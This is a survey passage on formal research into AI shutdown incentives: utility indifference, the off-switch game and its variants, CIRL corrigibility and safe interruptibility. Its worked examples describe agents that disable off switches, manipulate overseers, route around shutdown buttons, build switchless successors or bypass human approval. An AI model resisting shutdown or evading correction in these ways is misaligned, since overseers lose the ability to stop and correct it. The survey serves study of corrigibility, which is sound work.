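# Formal research on AI shutdown incentives, 2018 to 2022

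## The shutdown problem as it stood in 2016

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes that instruction, and otherwise does its task well. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The problem hardly arises for most machines, because an engineer can fit a switch that the machine cannot touch. It arises for an agent that can predict that someone may press the switch and can make this more or less likely, for example by cutting the wire, misleading the person in charge or building a second machine that has no switch.

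In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Mathematical work on the question began only in 2010, with a short technical report. By the end of 2016, it had produced a list of requirements that no known design met and a small game in which a robot has reason to leave its off switch alone. The formal research of 2018 to 2022 grew out of both.

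### Why an agent might resist

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it will rate actions that lead to shutdown very low and avoid them. It protects itself as a means to playing chess, and needs no built-in wish to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later summarized the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

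Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list of such means includes self-preservation and keeping one's present goals, and he thought the second was more fundamental for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another continues with the same goal.

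Later researchers mostly stated the argument in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward for each state or action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward function, and a discount rate, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. The agent follows a policy, which the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as a function from states to actions. A reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient and an agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the present step. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total,

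V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards and E is the average over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history, and an agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. An MDP is the special case in which the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, as in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020).

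Suppose the chess robot earns a reward of 1 for each day it plays, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Tonight its owner will switch it off with probability 0.5. If the owner does not, nobody will ever touch the switch again. Once shut down, the robot stays off and earns 0. If the robot plays today and leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5. If it spends today disabling the switch, it earns nothing today but plays every day afterwards, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy is to disable the switch.

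The result depends on the discount factor and the rewards. With γ = 0.5, playing forever is worth only 2, so leaving the switch alone is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for disabling it. The two options are equal at γ = 2/3, and below that the robot has no incentive to resist shutdown. If each day of play earned −1, the robot would instead have an incentive to get itself switched off as soon as possible.

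Omohundro allowed for exceptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he mentioned "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, to which the logic does not apply, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems. A more serious objection concerns agents with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing all the agent's goals and how it weighs them, which Bostrom's thesis does not supply. The objection seems right, but it does not change the chess robot's arithmetic. It shows that the arithmetic applies to particular reward functions, and how many reward functions behave this way must be established by proof.

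### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its first full mathematical statement. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They used "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. That is a broad notion: it includes not deceiving the programmers, and repairing safety measures that break. The shutdown button was their small test case, and they had no plans to fit one to a real machine. They asked for a utility function that satisfies five desiderata:

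1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause the press in any other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility function.

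The third requirement is less obvious than the rest. An agent that benefits from having its shutdown button pressed, but cannot reach the button, might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing it. Thorstad drops the requirement from his version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's normal utility function applies. If somebody does, a separate shutdown function assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down and less to anything else. This makes the first desideratum easy to meet, but choosing c is difficult.

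Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, a button press is worth c, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can also take a manipulative action that reduces the value of normal operation by 1 and cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Behaving normally yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, and manipulating yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, so the agent does better by manipulating whenever c is below 7.75. If a different action with the same loss of value raises the chance of a press to 0.9, the agent does better by taking it whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved in general that any such action has a threshold below which the agent will sacrifice value to avoid the press, or above which it will sacrifice value to cause it. The safe range narrows as manipulation requires a smaller sacrifice, and in the limit only c = 10 is safe, because the agent is then indifferent to whether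 anyone presses the button.

### Utility indifference and where it failed

Armstrong had already proposed a way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. In *Utility indifference* (2010) he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI would have reason to seize the detonator before doing anything else, unless it valued the explosion exactly as much as its absence, in which case it would probably not bother. Utility indifference corrects the agent's utility function so that the agent values shutdown as much as continuing to run. The designer subtracts the utility the agent expects if it is shut down and adds the utility it would have expected otherwise. This correction changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent instead received a fixed reward for being shut down, it might start out indifferent but would have a great deal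 to lose from shutdown after winning the lottery.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, rejected the obvious alternative to indifference, which was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He argued that planting a false belief in a powerful system would have unpredictable results, whereas indifference changes only what the system values. He also acknowledged that an indifferent agent does nothing to cause the button to be pressed or to protect it, and may dismantle the mechanism if it needs the raw materials.

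Soares and colleagues tested a version of the method against their list. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not accept even the smallest loss just to change the probability of a press. Until the press, it acts exactly as if it were maximising the normal utility function and were certain that no one would press the button, which satisfies the fifth desideratum on one reading of "otherwise".

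It completely fails the fourth requirement, on sub-agents. For example, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would not make even a slight extra effort to ensure that the machines halt on a shutdown command. If the machines kept running and spoiled the shutdown, the correction would fully compensate the agent for the loss, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it.

The second and third requirements also fail, for the subtler reason that the agent judges every plan by how well things go when nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent is watching a coin toss worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching passively is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would rise to 10, and the correction would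 credit the agent with the same 10 when the arm pressed the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, breaking the rule against causing the press. By the same logic, it would remove a device that pressed the button after heads, breaking the rule against preventing a press. Soares and colleagues called this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis had used against a rival theory of rational choice.

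They thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened without the button press might solve the news problem. The sub-agent failure looked harder to them, since compensation for losses under shutdown is what makes the agent indifferent. They were also unsure how much of its normal work an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient, as the fourth and fifth desiderata together require. They concluded that the problem remained wide open.

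### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues had early on dismissed the idea of making the agent uncertain about its own utility function. Their example was an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) returned to uncertainty in *The Off-Switch Game*, but their robot tries to maximise the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be, and treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about that utility.

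The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one proposed action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, or at least acts on it. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first, and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

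Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the robot proceed when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected payoff from waiting minus the payoff from the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is at least as good as acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0. Because this is true for every value of U, it is also true on average, so Δ is never negative. If the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, Δ is positive and waiting is the only optimal move.

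Take a robot that thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

| Robot's move | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Here Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. The robot is fairly confident that the action is good, but it still gains by asking, because the human will stop it exactly when stopping is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected payoff.

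The proof depends on the link between U and the human's decision to press the switch. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, triggered the switch instead, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off, which is roughly the result the indifference approach had reached. The model also assumes that U is actually drawn from the robot's distribution over it, and that the robot is right to expect a rational human. Otherwise, Δ measures only what the robot expects to gain, which may differ from what the human gets.

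Even in the model, the robot's incentive to wait for the human can be slight. It shrinks as the robot grows more certain of U. If the robot is sure of U and the human is rational, the incentive is zero, and any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice. A designer cannot fix this by making the robot very unsure of everything, because such a robot chooses too badly among its options to be of much use, and the loss grows with the number of options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

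The robot in the off-switch game has a positive reason to keep its switch working, whereas the 2015 attempt, based on indifference, gave the robot no preference either way. But the game covers only a single decision and includes no sub-agents or successors. The drugging example also remains a difficulty, because that agent's uncertainty covers the wrong possibilities, which the game rules out by assumption.

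### Who continued the work

Formal research on shutdown after 2016 came from a few institutions, and researchers often moved or collaborated between them. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong kept working on indifference, and Ryan Carey studied how the off-switch result can fail. Armstrong had written a 2016 paper on safe interruptibility with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change its final behaviour. At the Australian National University, Marcus Hutter and his students studied idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Hutter's student Tom Everitt moved to DeepMind and, with Carey and others, developed causal diagrams of agents' incentives.

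Russell's group at Berkeley continued to study robots that learn what people want. Two other Berkeley researchers, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, joined Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which aimed to prove for MDPs a version of what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words. Koen Holtman, working alone in Eindhoven in the Netherlands, returned to the five desiderata of 2015 and the sub-agent failure. He wrote his proofs alongside a simulator of the agents they describe.

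## The off-switch game with fallible humans and wrong models, from 2017

The original off-switch result, that the robot never does worse by waiting, depends on a rational human and a robot whose probabilities are correct. It also assumes that there is only one decision, that the human knows at least as much about it as the robot does, and that asking the human has no downside. From 2017 onwards, researchers relaxed these assumptions, mostly one at a time. In their models the robot still often defers, but only under conditions that a designer has to get right in advance.

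### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves considered a human who errs. Their example was a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They modelled error with a soft-max rule, under which the human lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how unreliable the human is. As β approaches 0, the human becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. In between, the human errs mostly when little is at stake.

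If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

A correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which the human's approval rises with the value of the action. The |μ| term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, and the σ² term is what it gains because corrections depend on U. The robot therefore waits for the human when it is unsure and the human is discerning, and bypasses the human when it is confident and the human is erratic, as when the human is a toddler.

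Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought the bell curve and the soft-max rule unrealistic and looked for a version that needed neither. Their human is p-rational, picking the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Game theory normally deals with rational players, so they recast this human as a rational player with unknown tastes, who wants the better outcome with probability p and its opposite with probability 1 − p. This is an instance of the Harsanyi transformation, a standard way to turn a player's uncertainty about a game into an opening move by "Nature" with known odds. Nature picks the value of the action and then the type of human, and the robot sees neither. Only the sign of U affects what the human does, so the many possible games reduce to four, one for each combination of a good or bad action and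 a human who is right or wrong about it.

Let q be the probability that the action is good, G its average value if it is good, and L the average loss if it is bad. Let r be the probability that the human is right about a good action, and s the probability that the human is right about a bad one. Then

acting is worth qG − (1 − q)L, and

waiting is worth qrG − (1 − q)(1 − s)L.

If the robot waits, a good action happens only when the human rightly approves it, and a bad action only when the human wrongly approves it. Subtracting one line from the other, acting beats waiting exactly when

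q(1 − r)G > (1 − q)sL.

The left side is the value that wrong vetoes destroy, and the right side is the harm that correct vetoes avert. (The condition printed in the paper has a wrong sign and subscript in one term. Read literally, it would mean that acting is never better. The version here follows from the paper's own definitions.)

Take again the action that is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 4, and waiting for a perfect human yields 8. For less reliable humans, waiting is worth the following:

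| Human | Chance of approving the good action | Chance of approving the bad action | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 3.2 |
| Soft-max, β = 10 | 73% | 12% | 5.4 |
| Soft-max, β = 20 | 62% | 27% | 3.9 |
| Overcautious | 40% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Approves almost everything | 100% | 99% | 4.04 |

When the human judges good and bad actions correctly with the same probability p, waiting is worth 12p − 4, and the robot does equally well by waiting or acting at p = 2/3. But the kind of error matters as much as the error rate. The robot defers to a human who approves almost everything but bypasses an overcautious one, which is awkward for safety because the overcautious human would have stopped every bad action.

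The formula in q, G, L, r and s holds only if the human's reliability does not depend on how good or bad the action is. Wängberg and colleagues therefore overstated their result when they concluded that these five numbers determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human always approves the 19 but approves the 1 only half the time. The average value is 10 and the average reliability is 75%, so the formula gives waiting a value of 7.5 for each good action, but the true value is 9.75. A soft-max human also errs more often when less is at stake, so the formula understates the value of waiting for such a human.

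### The cost of obedience

A robot may help a fallible human by disobeying them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked how much a person gives up by insisting on obedience. They argued that a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

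In their model, the human orders an action at every step, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Each action has a set of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot tries to maximise the same reward as the human, but only the human knows the weights, so the robot infers them from the orders using inverse reinforcement learning. Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, its expected extra reward compared with a robot that follows every order. For most of the analysis, they assumed that each step is independent of the last.

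A robot that never disobeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that the advantage is never negative for the optimal robot, which has a correct model and maximises expected reward. They also proved that this robot always obeys only if the human is rational. As it receives more orders, it learns the weights and eventually follows only the orders that are best. If 80% of a person's orders are the best available, the robot will eventually disobey the other 20%, and the person will be better off. The eventual gain is larger when the human is less reliable, although noisier orders also slow the robot's learning.

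All this assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots that lacked features the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than a blindly obedient robot would have. Robots with extra features were more obedient than robots with the true model, and still earned more than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

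The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior belief. If the designer caps the size of the weights, this robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Its behavior also doesn't change if the designer has misjudged how noisy the human is. The optimal robot has neither property, so it is more fragile than the maximum-likelihood robot when the model is wrong, even though it is the best design when the model is correct.

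Milli and colleagues used this early obedience to build a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features almost always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that features are missing. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test raised the reward of robots that lacked features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

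### An error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; revised 2018) considers a robot with a bug. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a human and a robot pursue the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The paper studies model misspecification, which is an error in the assumptions built into an agent, such as a wrong reward function or prior, that the agent cannot detect through its own reasoning.

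In Carey's basic game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as recommended in the off-switch game, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order from the human can change its choice.

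The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human then loses 50, for an expected loss of 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the human's expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so the human would do better never to switch the robot on.

Carey then added a button state, a point on the risky path at which the human can order the robot to shut down for a payoff of 0. The button alone changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and ignores the order. If a hard-coded rule forces the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

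The hard-coded rule stops working once the robot can avoid the button state. The faulty robot knows that it would have to obey a shutdown order and that the human occasionally gives orders at random, so it can be sure of continuing to operate only if it never enters that state. It takes the detour, which makes the expected value of the game negative again.

Carey tried to remove the incentive for the detour by changing the reward for shutting down. A large reward makes both the faulty robot and the working robot shut down, so the game is worth 0. Carey also tested what he calls a very naive version of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the robot would expect from carrying on once it has reached the button. If the detour reduces the robot's reward even slightly, the robot goes past the button, the human shuts it down, and the game is again worth 0.9.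 If the detour increases the reward slightly, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot takes it and the human again faces an expected loss. The detour can also represent the robot turning itself into a machine without a shutdown mechanism, so the example reproduces the sub-agent failure of 2015.

Keeping the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes does not solve the problem either, because its choice is then often undefined. If a designer had it ask the human whenever it was indifferent, it would ask in every button state, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

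### Whether more uncertainty would help

An obvious reply is that Carey's faulty robot was too certain. Suppose it allowed a 10% chance that it had the sign wrong, and the human gives the wrong order about shutdown one time in 100. On receiving a shutdown order, the robot would put a probability of about 84% on the risky action being worth −50, and it would shut down. On this view, a robot that took enough hypotheses seriously would defer to the human, whatever had gone wrong.

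Carey agreed that the off-switch theorems apply to a robot whose prior and reward function contain no errors, but thought that avoiding such errors in practice would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations. Those approximations would need to be free of bugs and to let the robot learn the important facts in every future situation where its values might prove wrong. People want a shutdown button for cases where such assurances have failed.

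Carey also showed how a robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues had proposed and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot cannot tell a better action from a worse one and gives both the same label. While obeying orders, it appears to predict the human's choices perfectly. Once it starts deciding for itself, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

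The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's research, makes a related objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Like the drugging agent of 2015, it will not give up its plan, whatever answer it receives.

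The page of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) includes a defence of the CIRL approach, which is that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey had conceded that some part of the system must work, but wanted that part to be as small as possible. It would be a module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. Carey also wanted the robot to have a small incentive to keep the module, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. The 0.9 result supports the idea of an override, but the detour shows that an override alone is not enough. The incentive to keep it is much harder to supply, because incentives come from the reward function, which may contain the error. Carey thought such a design feasible but did not provide one.

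Freedman and Gleave found that minor changes to three other assumptions can also stop the robot from deferring: that the game is played only once, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. They suggested treating corrigibility (here, the robot's willingness to let a human stop it) as a matter of degree, since near-ideal behaviour might still prevent the worst outcomes.

### When the robot knows things the human does not

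In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and keeps the others, including that the human is perfectly rational and that the human and AI share a payoff.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only they know which. The AI assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

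| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. A person on version 1.0 should refuse, since the average payoff from running the code is −1, and a person on version 2.0 should agree, since the average is 2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they can agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes has reason to bypass the off switch.

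Garber and colleagues showed that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks. If the person sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Deference can also fall when the assistant has less information or can send more messages. In some of their examples, one extra message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. The best policy is simple only at the extremes, where always waiting is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never waiting is optimal if the assistant knows everything the human knows.

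Garber and colleagues argued that bypassing the human is concerning even though it raises the human's payoff in these examples, because the assistant may be avoiding shutdown to maximise a payoff function that leaves out part of what the person wants. They left open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Aran Nayebi later proved that a differently structured utility function restores obedience in a single round of this game.

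### Learning preferences from messages

The robot in these off-switch games starts with a belief about U that the models take as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, had the robot learn it from a list of comparisons the human sends, for example that a risotto with 6.5 units of butter is better than one with 3.5. The robot uses a statistical method to estimate a range of plausible utility functions for the human and their probabilities. It then considers a new recipe and either makes it, sticks with the old one or lets the human decide.

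Benavoli and colleagues criticised Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. With only two options, this disagreement is just about interpretation, since failing to pick the better option means picking the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues instead model a human who compares options with random noise, and so errs most often between options of similar value.

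The results largely agree with those of the original game as long as communication carries no penalty. Adding a penalty makes the robot defer less often. With any penalty, however small, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has.

Benavoli and colleagues also allowed for options that the human cannot rank. In one version, the human cannot distinguish two recipes whose values are very close, and so chooses both. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, each reduced by a penalty for imprecision. The designer tells the robot to judge by either the lower or the higher payoff, and whether the robot defers depends on that choice. If the human has several conflicting utility functions, the robot may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

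Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while three methods that retained some uncertainty led to similar decisions. They concluded that designers should avoid learning methods that don't measure uncertainty. This conclusion follows within their model, which assumes that the human and robot share the same correct prior. They acknowledged that this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications, so the simulations do not answer Carey's objection.

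Other researchers have extended the game to longer interactions and more players. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking across many situations, and the off-switch game is the single-step case. The AI asks because of rewards it has learned, whereas the original robot asked because it was uncertain about what the human wanted. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) generalises the game to several agents. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer as a group. They might not, because an agent that expects a rival to act without asking may lose out by waiting.

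### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, returned to the simple game and showed that it can fail without a programming error. In the example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.9, and an approved booking is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

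Suppose there is a small probability ε that Alice's answer does not reflect what she wants, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This is the same comparison as for the p-rational human, with p equal to 1 − ε. The more confident Rob is, the lower the threshold, so for any error rate above zero there is some prior belief that leads Rob to book without asking.

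The example also shows that deferring differs from gathering free information, because deferring binds Rob to Alice's answer. By the theorem about free information, hearing her answer could never make Rob worse off by its own estimate if it could then choose freely. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so hearing her is worth 40, the same as not hearing her. Deferring is worth slightly less, so the theorem doesn't give Rob a reason to defer.

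Not every agent will want free information, either. The theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can reasonably refuse information because the information might mislead it. An agent without precise probabilities can also reasonably refuse, and a designer might want either kind of agent. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general. Neth argued that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

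Milli and colleagues would say that Rob is right not to defer to an unreliable signal. Neth accepted this for a Rob with reasonable prior beliefs, but the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on its prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. Carey had reached much the same conclusion by considering a programming error.

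None of this shows that such failures would be common. Neth replied that people often send misleading signals about what they want, and that a single failure could be irreversible, as when a robot adopts a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Proving that a robot will always defer takes strong assumptions that may not hold for real agents, and weaker assumptions that cover more agents prove very little. Neth left open whether some intermediate assumptions would be realistic and still strong enough for the proof.

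## Learning agents that are interrupted or overridden, 2016 to 2021

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which reasons about its switch in advance, many agents learn by trial and error. Such an agent may come to avoid its switch because it collected more reward when nobody pressed it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep people's interventions from biasing what an agent learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns 0. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

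Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. Let I be 1 when someone calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and let θ (theta) be the probability that the agent then responds. Its behaviour is

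INT(π) = θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π,

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. After many interruptions, the agent acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

The probability θ that the agent obeys a button press has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stop in the same place never learns what lies beyond that point. One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a state. With c = 1, the agent would still have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a button press on its hundredth visit, which is a serious drawback in an emergency button.

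### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry towards a target. If the step earned r and led to state s′, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′), and

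Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrated the difference with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8.

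Suppose people interrupt the agent on half of its visits to the second state. Q-learning still values the first a at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because its target uses the best action in the second state, whatever the agent does there. From the interruptions, it learns only that b earns nothing in that state, which is true. Sarsa's target uses the forced action half the time. That action is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, so Sarsa values the first a at no more than 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75. This is less than 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose b and avoids the state where people can interrupt it.

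Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite MDP where the agent can get from every state to every other, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. The changed version computes its update target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one. They did not know whether every algorithm could be modified so easily, and gave policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as an example of one that might not be.

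### Several agents learning at once

These proofs cover a single learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gave an example of two self-driving cars sharing a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam can still take control, but he no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

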